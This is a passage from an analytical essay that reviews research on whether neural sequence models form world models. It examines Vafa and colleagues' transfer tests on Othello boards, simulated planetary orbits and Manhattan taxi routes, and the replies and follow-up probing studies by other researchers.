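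Vafa and colleagues say that the opposite is true in general, and that models that do better on the bias metrics transfer better. They combine the two metrics into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), in which higher is better, and report correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks. But they describe these correlations as unsigned, so the figures show the strength of the relation and not its direction.

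The direction can be calculated from the bias scores and accuracies in the paper's tables, which cover five untrained and five pretrained networks. The first row below reproduces the sizes printed in the latest version of the paper, and every sign is negative. The other rows are further calculations from the same tables.

| Correlation with accuracy | Majority tiles | Board balance | Edge balance |
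|---|---|---|---|
| R-IB/(1 − D-IB), all ten networks | −0.48 | −0.65 | −0.96 |
| The same without the untrained RNN | −0.55 | −0.49 | −0.43 |
| R-IB alone, all ten | +0.53 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| D-IB alone, all ten | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| R-IB + D-IB − 1, all ten | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.32 |

As printed, then, the tables contradict the claim, because networks with a better ratio transferred worse. The earlier version of the paper has different numbers, but they also give negative correlations (−0.44, −0.75 and −0.54). In the latest version, the caption of the transfer table gives the ratio as R-IB/D-IB instead. That formula produces positive correlations, between 0.70 and 0.78, but they don't match the sizes of the printed correlations. It would also make little sense as a measure of quality, because a network would score higher for failing to tell states apart.

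The correlation of −0.96 does not show that a bias towards the true state harms transfer, because most of it comes from one network, the untrained RNN. The ratio becomes very large when D-IB is close to 1. The untrained RNN has an R-IB of 0.228 and a D-IB of 0.990, so its predictions are close to random, yet its ratio is 22.8. No other network's ratio is above 4.6, and the pretrained transformer's is 1.9. The untrained RNN is also by far the least accurate on edge balance, at 0.816, while the other nine networks are all above 0.95.

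Leaving it out weakens that figure but doesn't make any of the three correlations positive, because pretraining always raised accuracy and lowered the ratio for every network except the LSTM. The five pretrained networks alone don't settle the matter either. Their correlations are around −0.6, but removing the pretrained RNN makes all three positive, and four points are too few to rank the methods.

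The separate scores are more informative than the combined score, which weights them equally and has almost no relation to accuracy on two of the tasks. Networks that gave consistent answers for the same board tended to transfer better, as Vafa and colleagues would expect. But networks that gave varied answers for different boards tended to transfer worse, which Vafa and colleagues would not expect.

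*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* offers some support for the general idea from outside this dispute.

In this 2025 paper, the researchers trained networks on cube puzzles and gave some of them explicit training in how the cube's state works. Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately from those networks than from the others. The researchers then replaced the internal representation of one cube state with that of another that needed different moves, and the networks with explicit training switched more often to a good move for the new state. The better representation came from a different training objective, so the result does not show that next-token training would produce it.

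### Random labels for whole boards

A low D-IB might go together with good transfer because the probe penalises models for treating similar boards alike. The probe labels each board independently at random, so a board's label has no connection with the label of a board that differs by one disc. Real tasks are rarely like that. Changing one disc seldom changes who has the majority, for example, so a learner that treats similar boards alike will need fewer examples. It will also make the same prediction for many different boards, which lowers D-IB.

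Unseen boards cause a related problem. A learner could represent every board exactly, remember the labels it has seen, and answer 0 for every other board. Its R-IB would be perfect. If it had seen labels for a share s of the boards, its D-IB would be 1 − (1 − s)², because its answers for two different boards always match when both are unseen and match half the time otherwise. With labels for 39% of the boards, it would score about 0.63, about the same as the pretrained transformer. A D-IB at that level is therefore compatible with a full representation of the board.

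The effect of extra examples only partly fits this account. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853, but its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. The objection can't explain that fall, because a learner that treats similar boards alike, or one that answers 0 by default, must also treat identical boards alike. With 500 examples, the transformer gave different labels to about 21% of pairs of games that had reached the same board. It must have relied partly on something other than the board, perhaps the order of the moves.

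R-IB is therefore the better evidence against these networks. The paper emphasises the grouping of boards by their legal moves, which would be merging, but a low R-IB means that the network treats two routes to the same board differently, which is closer to fracture. The result on the line supports this reading. There, 100 examples will almost always cover all five positions and leave no unseen states to guess about, yet the transformer's R-IB was still low.

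The framework allows less demanding tests, in which the experimenter restricts the new tasks to functions that vary smoothly with the state and compares the network with an ideal learner given the same restriction. Vafa and colleagues restricted the tasks this way for planetary orbits, but for Othello they allowed every possible labelling.

### What fine-tuning does to the board

The probe also has to change the network to test it. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning all layers at the same rate can substantially distort pretrained features and worsen generalisation. So a network might start with a good representation of the board, lose part of it while fitting 100 random labels, and score poorly on what remains.

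How likely this is depends on the set-up. According to *Optimal Representation Size* (2026), when fine-tuning starts from a new output layer with small weights, most of the adaptation can happen in that layer while the rest of the network changes relatively little, although full fine-tuning can also alter the representation itself. Studies of trained models mostly find that fine-tuning reuses what the model has already learned. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes two such studies from 2024. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on simple synthetic tasks added a small transformation on top of existing capabilities. Prakash and colleagues traced how a language model tracks which entity has which attribute, and found that the same components played the same role after fine-tuning, but more strongly. Neither study used random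 labels, where preserving what the network has already learned would help less.

Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps in the Othello experiments, which gives some evidence on whether fine-tuning damages a network's representation of the board. If it does, the scores should be best early on. For four of the five networks, R-IB + D-IB − 1 was highest after only 10 steps. Between 10 and 100 steps it fell from 0.51 to 0.41 for Mamba and from 0.32 to 0.17 for the LSTM, but only from 0.36 to 0.33 for the transformer. Even after 10 steps, the transformer gave different labels to about 11% of same-board pairs, so damage that builds up over a long fine-tuning run can't account for most of its inconsistency.

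Vafa and colleagues can also reply that they set out to test the pretrained network as a learning algorithm, and that whatever fine-tuning does to its weights is part of how it learns. That is the right thing to measure for someone who plans to fine-tune the network on a new task. But a low score is only limited evidence about the network before fine-tuning.

Freezing the inner layers and fitting only a new output layer would help to separate the two questions. Fine-tuning could not then damage the network's representation of the board, so if same-board pairs still got different labels, the cause would be what the new layer picked up. This is quite possible even in a network that represents the board almost perfectly, because its activations can also carry the latest move and the order of earlier ones. A hundred random labels may be too few for the new layer to learn which of this information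 to ignore.

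## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Planetary orbits allow a fairer test than Othello boards with random labels, because a planet's position and speed change smoothly, and so do most of the quantities a physicist would calculate from them.

Planetary orbits are also a famous case of accurate prediction without an underlying explanation. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would appear. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. According to MIT's article, Newton's formulas also apply to cannonballs and tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler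 did would handle new tasks in a way consistent with Newton's law.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an exact ellipse. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The training data did not include masses, speeds or forces.

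To turn positions into tokens, the team divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Each bin was about 0.014 AU (2 million kilometres) wide. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

The predictions were highly accurate on new solar systems, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

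### Measuring similarity between states

Orbits need a graded form of the probe used for Othello, where two games either reach the same board or don't. Two orbits almost never reach exactly the same state, but their states can be more or less alike.

Vafa and colleagues describe the state of a planet and its star by six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity and two for the masses. Each new task is a linear function of these numbers. As before, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each task. For any two inputs x and x′, they then measured how far apart the copies' answers were on average:

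d(x, x′) = E[ (m̂_D(x) − m̂_D(x′))² ]

They calculated the same distance for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the list of positions. If the network generalises from the state as the oracle does, the two distances should agree for every pair, so a plot of one against the other should follow a 45-degree line.

The oracle's distance has a simple meaning. Suppose a task multiplies the six numbers s by random weights w, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the results. If the oracle learns the task perfectly, its average squared gap between two states is E[(w·s − w·s′)²] = ‖s − s′‖², which is the ordinary squared distance between the two lists of numbers. (This is only approximate here, because the team drew 50 sets of weights for each task and kept the one that best preserved distances.)

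The network's results were far from the line. It gave similar answers for some very different states and different answers for some very similar ones. Replacing the linear oracle with a small neural network made little difference.

### Learning forces from a few labels

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to output a quantity from Newton's theory, the force on each of the solar system's eight planets, with 1% of the points labelled. The predicted forces often had the wrong size and direction. An oracle that averaged the labels of the two nearest true states did well with the same share of labels.

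This failure is hard to excuse, because the task was easier than it sounds. The team scaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length 1, which removes the masses. Each scaled force is an arrow towards the Sun with length (r_min/r)², where r is the planet's current distance from the Sun and r_min is its smallest. For a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the length hardly changes, so the network only had to learn the Sun's direction from each position.

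A larger test covered the size of the force in 10,000 systems, each with one star and one planet. Here the planet's mass does matter, because force equals mass times acceleration. But the planet's acceleration around a star of mass M is GM/r², which does not depend on the planet's own mass. In these simulations, one planet could be 10,000 times as massive as another and still follow the same path, so their positions would be identical even though the forces on them would differ 10,000-fold.

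To get round this, Vafa and colleagues added two labelled points from each of the 1,000 test systems to the fine-tuning data. One label is enough in principle, because if the force is F₁ at distance r₁, it is F₁(r₁/r)² at any other distance r on the same orbit.

But the labels were in the fine-tuning data, not in the network's input, so the network had to store in its weights what amounts to a separate planet mass for every test system. The oracle received both masses directly. Its success shows that the forces follow from the true state, but the positions alone do not contain all of that state.

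### Five formulas from one network

To find out what law the network's answers followed, the team used symbolic regression, a search through short formulas for the one that best fits some data. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predicted forces each. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times. The network's gave these:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
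| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each "galaxy" is a random sample from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so it had no way to apply a different law to each sample. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when no short one fits well, and in that case small changes in the data can easily change which formula it returns. It is safer to conclude that the network's forces do not follow Newton's law or, probably, any other compact law.

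A further check partly answers the objection about masses. The team trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies, with both masses drawn from the same range, between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the Sun's. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly around their common centre of mass, so their masses can be recovered from their paths. The ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the sum.

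The team also made the probe easier by labelling two points on each trajectory and asking for the rest. The results were still poor. Symbolic regression on the forces gave F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which is also wrong, although the force correctly grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance.

### A small test of commercial models

In July 2025, Vafa and colleagues also reported a test of three commercial language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put data from five solar systems in the prompts. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with a number called "Outcome" for ten of them, and the model had to predict the other 440 outcomes. The researchers did not tell the models that the outcomes were forces.

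In the paper's example prompt, a model that guessed an inverse-square force could have calculated the last outcome from a known one. At position (−26.06, −7.01), the known outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance from the sun is 728.3. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the model could have filled in the blank as 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

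Most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4.

These formulas are little evidence of how the models reasoned. The models were never given the masses, and five solar systems have only five pairs of them. The true force in the example changes by only about 11% over all 450 positions, and in two of the other systems it changes by a few per cent. A formula that gives each system its own nearly constant value can therefore fit much of the data without including distance.

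Some reports of the result were also wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary from the time, says the commercial models predicted trajectories accurately and then invented strange laws, but nobody asked them to predict trajectories. Its better point is that the main experiment's 109-million-parameter network is roughly 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, so the network's failure may not carry over to them.

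All three commercial models are now several generations old. The closest tests of newer models instead require the model to work out an unfamiliar law and write it down. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces, such as gravity that fades faster than it should or comes partly from invisible particles. A model chooses where to release test particles, sees their noisy paths, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts new paths. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively.

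Those models had been told to look for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models that explored simulated rooms with no task and no hint that the physics was altered. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and properly supported it in 16.7% of its runs, and eleven other models never did. When GPT-6 Astra was told to look for a law and given a clue about the scene, its rate rose to 28.6%. So the missing label on the forces in the 2025 test may have mattered, though a hint alone would probably not have been enough for every model.

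Accurate prediction is still a weak sign that a model has found the right law. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, propose formulas for real scientific data, then compared pairs of models on the same problem. The formula that fitted new data better was also the more scientifically valid one only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

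These newer tests show that current models can sometimes recover a force law from motion, so the 2025 test is a poor guide to what language models can do now. But the newer tests let models run experiments and use code, so their results are not evidence about the networks' internal representations.

### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

In the main reply to the orbit experiment, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) study only small transformers and blame the result on how Vafa and colleagues set theirs up. They argue that a transformer can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how it receives positions, whether it trains on noisy histories, and how many past positions it can see.

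Liu and colleagues begin with the tokens, each of which stands for a bin of coordinate values. Every token's embedding starts as a random list of numbers, so before training the token for 1.00 AU is no more like the token for 1.02 AU than like the one for −40 AU. The network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Using the network released by Vafa and colleagues, they fitted a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding, with an R² of about 0.86.

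An R² of 0.86 means very large errors in position here. Coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU have a standard deviation of 28.9 AU, so the typical error is √0.14 × 28.9, or about 11 AU. That is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn, and about 750 times the width of a bin.

Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" for a world model, since calculating r, and therefore 1/r², requires knowing where things are. But the network predicts positions far more precisely than 11 AU, so it must get finer information from its tokens in some other way. Liu and colleagues accept that the coordinates could be there in a nonlinear form. The probe also gives every bin equal weight, including those near the edge that planets seldom visit, so the map is probably better for ordinary orbits than it looks.

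The poor map may matter more for new tasks. If neighbouring positions have similar embeddings, the network can apply what it learns from a label at one position to those nearby. Otherwise, it may have to learn about each small region separately, and labels on 1% of the points will leave most regions with no labels. This would help explain why a network with nearly perfect forecasts could not learn the direction of the Sun.

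To find out when a good map forms, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a simpler problem, a point that moves back and forth along a line as a sine wave. They varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, and found that the shortfall from a perfect map follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. More bins need more data because each bin appears less often. Increasing the embedding size beyond about eight dimensions did not help further.

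This law cannot by itself explain the released network, the case that prompted it. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, the law predicts a shortfall of about one ten-millionth, but the measured shortfall is 0.14, more than a million times larger. Liu and colleagues' larger runs, with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, already improved more slowly than the law implies. The law still supports the general claim that many bins make a map harder to learn.

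Using fewer bins also has a drawback, because positions become less precise. With 128 bins over the same 100 AU, each would be 0.78 AU wide, and the Earth's whole orbit would span fewer than three.

### Continuous positions and noisy histories

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better, a result that Liu and colleagues think they can explain.

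They trained transformers on the orbits of single planets around a fixed star, with 100 positions per orbit. Given the first 50 positions, the network had to generate the next 50, feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. Small errors grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Representing positions as tokens limits this somewhat, because every prediction must fall in one of a fixed set of bins.

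The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while still asking for the true next position. The network minimises

Σ ‖ r_{i+1} − f(r_i + σε_i, …, r_0 + σε_0) ‖²

where r_i is the position at step i, ε_i is random noise and σ sets its strength. The network thus learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong histories, which is what it will face when it runs on its own output. A moderate σ of 0.1 worked best, on orbits whose average radius was around 1.

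With the noise, continuous positions outperformed tokens at every amount of training data when each method used its best settings. Without it, tokens could do better when data were plentiful, as they were for Vafa and colleagues.

### Two past positions or a hundred

The most interesting result concerns context length, which is how much of the preceding sequence the network can use. Liu and colleagues trained continuous networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for Newton's quantities (the size and components of the force) and Kepler's (the dimensions of the ellipse and a vector that points along its long axis).

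| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² about 0.999 | R² about 0.9 |
| 100 | R² about 0.9 | R² about 0.998 |

At an R² of 0.9, errors are about a third as large as the quantity's normal spread, compared with roughly 3% to 4% of that spread for the higher R² values. Each network therefore also represents much of the other description, but only roughly.

Newton's laws suggest why two positions should favour force. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

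r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² × a(t), with a = −GM r/|r|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. A network given only two positions can get the straight line by simple arithmetic, so what remains is mainly to compute the acceleration.

The force is then also easy to find, since subtracting straight-line motion from the predicted position leaves approximately the acceleration times a constant. The probe's success therefore follows partly from accurate prediction, but not completely, because on the most elongated orbits a planet near its star moves too far in one step for this approximation to hold.

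With 100 positions, the network can do better by fitting an ellipse to them. The force changes at every step, but the ellipse stays the same, so each new position helps determine it. In the simulations, each position has noise of 0.1 and the time step is 0.2, so a velocity calculated from two positions has an error of √2 × 0.1/0.2, or about 0.7 in each direction. That is large compared with the speed on a circular orbit of radius 1, which is only 1. Fitting one curve through many positions averages out most of this noise. Networks with longer contexts did predict better, especially many steps ahead.

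The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that such biases require little knowledge of the law the model is meant to learn. That is fair for smooth positions and noisy training, but less so for the context length, which Liu and colleagues set to two past positions because a law like Newton's requires exactly that many. Still, this approach assumes much less than earlier work did. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network by Lemos and colleagues that recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, but with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

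### Is an ellipse a crude state?

If the long-context network works like Kepler, has it merged states that Newton would keep apart? This can be settled by calculation when the star's mass is fixed. Choose units in which GM = 1, as Liu and colleagues do. The Newtonian state is then four numbers, the planet's position (x, y) and its velocity (v_x, v_y). With r for the distance and v for the speed, they determine the ellipse:

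- half the long axis, a, from 1/a = 2/r − v²
- the vector A = (v_y L − x/r, −v_x L − y/r), where L = x v_y − y v_x

The vector A points from the star toward the planet's closest approach, and its length e is the eccentricity, which measures how elongated the ellipse is. Half the short axis is b = a√(1 − e²), so a and e determine it. Specifying the ellipse therefore takes three numbers (a and the two components of A), one fewer than the state.

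The missing number is where the planet is along its path. Here are two points on the same orbit:

| | Closest to the star | Farthest from the star |
|---|---|---|
| Position | (0.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| Velocity | (0, 1.73) | (0, −0.58) |
| a and b | 1 and 0.87 | 1 and 0.87 |
| A | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Acceleration, 1/r² | 4 | 0.44 |

The ellipse is the same in both columns, although the star's pull differs ninefold. A network that kept only the ellipse would have a coarsened state in the strict sense, because it would merge all the points of an orbit into a single state.

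But no network could predict the next position from the ellipse alone, and this one always receives the current position as input. With the ellipse known and the planet at (0.5, 0), the distance gives an acceleration of 4, and v² = 2/r − 1/a gives a speed of √3, or about 1.73. The velocity is tangent to the ellipse, and the previous position shows the direction of travel. So the ellipse and the position together are a complete state, in different coordinates from Newton's.

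The force contains less information than the full state. With GM fixed, the force per unit of mass depends only on position, and its size and direction determine the exact position but not the velocity. Finding the force in the two-position network shows that the network has computed a useful nonlinear function of the planet's position, which would count as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria. It does not show that this network has more information about the planet than the other one does.

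In the original experiment the stars' masses varied, so an ellipse and a position were not quite enough to calculate a planet's acceleration. A planet on the same ellipse around a star four times as massive goes round twice as fast. But a network has to track this speed to predict where on the ellipse the planet will be next, and the period T gives the star's pull through GM = 4π²a³/T². Kepler's description plus a period is therefore enough to calculate the acceleration. Neither description gives the planet's own mass.

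### What the reply leaves untested

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer and studied its answers. They did not examine its internal representations, although Liu and colleagues say the study found no gravitational force there. The two groups therefore measured different things, and both results could be correct.

Liu and colleagues did not test transfer either. They measured how well their networks predicted orbits and what linear probes could read from the networks, taking the best result from any layer. They did not fine-tune the networks on forces or any other new task, and they did not edit the activations to see whether the encoded force or ellipse affects the predictions. A linear probe for force resembles a transfer task in which only a new output layer is trained, so an R² of 0.999 is encouraging. But good transfer means learning from few labels, and the probes were not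 designed to measure how few that layer needs.

The setting was also easier. Every orbit had the same star in the same place, a single planet and the same time step, and planet mass was not a factor.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the paper, Liu writes that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues has learned a Keplerian world model. That is a reasonable guess, but the team ran its ellipse probes on Liu's own networks, which received continuous positions. In the released network, the team measured only the map of the bins. Probing that network for ellipses would be a simple way to check.

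### Kepler's state under Newton's probe

A network with a complete Keplerian state could still do badly on the orbit probe, because the probe depends on how far apart two states are, and that distance changes with the choice of coordinates. Vafa and colleagues say that their method is insensitive to equivalent representations because it depends only on whether two states are equal. This is true for Othello boards and positions on the line, but not for orbits.

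Two planets at their closest approach to the star, both at distance 1 and with speeds of 1.2 and 1.3, are close together in Newton's coordinates. But their ellipses are very different, because half the long axis, from 1/a = 2 − v², is 1.79 for the slower planet and 3.23 for the faster one. Conversely, the two points in the table above are far apart in Newton's coordinates but lie on the same ellipse. A learner that generalised by ellipses would therefore tend to give different answers for similar Newtonian states and similar answers for different ones, which is the pattern Vafa and colleagues observed.

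This does not show that their network was such a learner, because a network with no consistent description would produce the same pattern. The failure to point at the Sun fits that second possibility better, since the Sun's direction is easy to get from a position in either description.

Fine-tuning on a Keplerian quantity, such as an orbit's eccentricity, would help to decide whether the network is biased towards Kepler's state or limited by its tokens. If it could learn eccentricity but not acceleration from a few labels, it would have a bias towards Kepler's state. If it could learn neither, the tokens would be a more likely cause, and the same test on a network with continuous positions could confirm this. The probe can only test world models that someone proposes, so Vafa and colleagues would like methods that find a network's own.

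There is still a good reason to prefer Newton's description, but it concerns how states change. Kepler's rule that a planet stays on its ellipse fails if a second star passes by, while Newton's law still works once the second star's force is added. In the paper, Liu and colleagues accordingly treat the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that lacks the real mechanism. In the post, Liu is more generous and points out that people can predict the flight of a ball without Newton's equations. Liu also suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where there is no fixed curve to continue. Training only on single planets around single stars does not favor Newton's description over Kepler's.

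## Manhattan taxi routes: an incoherent map in the outputs, a faithful one inside

The dispute over transfer began a year before the orbit experiment, with *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). In it, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The networks gave excellent directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes looked little like Manhattan. Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of one of these networks and found a good map in them.

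### Legal turns and impossible streets

The data represent Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, each stretch labeled with one of eight compass directions. No intersection has two exits with the same label, so a starting point and a list of turns determine where the taxi is. Each training route consists of an origin, a destination, the turns between them and an end-of-ride token. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

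Vafa and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three kinds of route. The first learned from 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second learned from 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which the researchers lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic. The third learned from 91 million random walks, in which the taxi takes a random exit at each intersection and the destination is wherever the walk ends.

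By the usual measures, all three networks did very well. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns. For pairs of origins and destinations that were not in the training data, they produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

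To see what map the outputs implied, the team sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of points and had a program draw streets to fit them. The program puts the intersections in their true places and uses real streets wherever it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, it adds a street to whichever nearby intersection lets the rest of the route continue longest. For the random-walk network, the resulting map included flyovers and streets labelled north-west that head east. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) told the public that a model can give near-perfect directions without forming an accurate internal map.

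The drawing is a harsh summary because a single illegal turn adds a permanent false street, no matter how often the network gets that corner right on other routes. Beckmann and colleagues later found that the random-walk network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of such rides. At that rate, about 540 of the 6,400 rides would include one.

Vafa and colleagues anticipated this objection. They added errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and got a much cleaner map than the network's. But each added error changed the label of only one turn. The rest of the route still fits the true streets, so the program can often repair the error by adding a short false street to a neighbouring intersection. When the network loses track of its position, it continues the route as if from somewhere else, and the program has to add a longer false street. The comparison therefore rules out isolated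 copying errors as the explanation, but the network could still have a good map and sometimes lose track of its position on it.

The team also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
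|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

A typical shortest-path route has about 39 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes (0.99^39) have no detour. The shortest-path network completed 66% of routes, so a single detour seems to have been enough to make it fail on most of the routes that had one.

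### Same state, same continuations

To test for a coherent map more generally, Vafa and colleagues turned to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. It compares histories by what can follow them. Write sz for a history s followed by a continuation z. Histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if

for every continuation z, s₁z is legal exactly when s₂z is legal.

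*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) calls a continuation a distinguishing suffix if it is legal after one of two histories but not the other. By the theorem, the smallest system that fits a domain has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories, so two histories reach the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

A simple example is a town with nine intersections in a 3×3 grid, where every street is one-way and runs either east or south. A taxi starts in the north-west corner. "East, south" and "south, east" both bring it to the centre, while "east" alone brings it to the middle of the top row. Both places have an exit to the east and one to the south, so checking which next turns are legal doesn't distinguish them. The continuations "south, south", "south, east, south" and "east, south, south" do, because all three are legal from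 the middle of the top row but go one step too far south from the centre. Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest continuations that distinguish two states the boundary between them.

Now take a network that has learned this town with two small faults. After "east, south", it gives another "south" a probability of less than 1%, although that turn is legal. After "east, east", which leads to the north-east corner, it gives a third "east" a probability of 2%, although the street ends there. Its top prediction is still legal everywhere. Suppose we say that a network accepts a continuation if it gives each turn in the continuation a probability of more than 1%.

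The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. This network accepts "south" after "south, east" but not after "east, south", so it fails the test for that pair.

The distinction test takes routes to two different states, in this case "east" and "south, east", and gives two scores. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network reproduces. The network gets two of the three continuations in that boundary and misses "south, south", so its recall is 2/3. Precision is the share of the network's boundary that is correct. The network's boundary contains the two correct continuations and "east, east", which it accepts only after the first route, so its precision is also 2/3.

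Manhattan has too many possible continuations to check them all, so the team checked a sample. To test compression, they took a pair of routes, generated 30 continuations after one, and checked the probability the model assigned to each turn in them after the other. The pair failed if any turn had a probability of 1% or less.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
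| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly. But when two routes led to the same state, it treated them as equivalent in only half the pairs tested. This score, called compression, rose to 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

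The full test is very strict. A pair passes only if every prediction across 30 continuations passes, which means 2,400 predictions if each continuation has 80 turns. If disagreements were independent, a rate of about 3 in 10,000 predictions would be enough to fail half the pairs.

The 1% threshold also matters, and Balogh and Jelasity criticise it as ad hoc. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression rises to 0.79, and its distinction recall is still 0.97. With a threshold of one in a million, compression reaches 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11, because the network then accepts almost anything. The size of this network's defect therefore depends a good deal on the threshold. The other two networks do badly at all four thresholds that Vafa and colleagues tried, with recall never above 0.34.

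The same tests separated the two Othello networks discussed earlier. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

Vafa and colleagues also adapted the tests to general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. The researchers then gave it pairs of differently worded clue sets that left the same arrangements open, and asked after each set whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 passed on a pair only if its answers matched for all five statements tested, and its compression score was 0.21. If the statements were independent, that corresponds to consistent answers on roughly 73% of them. This is still poor for a model that solved all the puzzles, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

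### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction per intersection in activation space. To find the taxi's position on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

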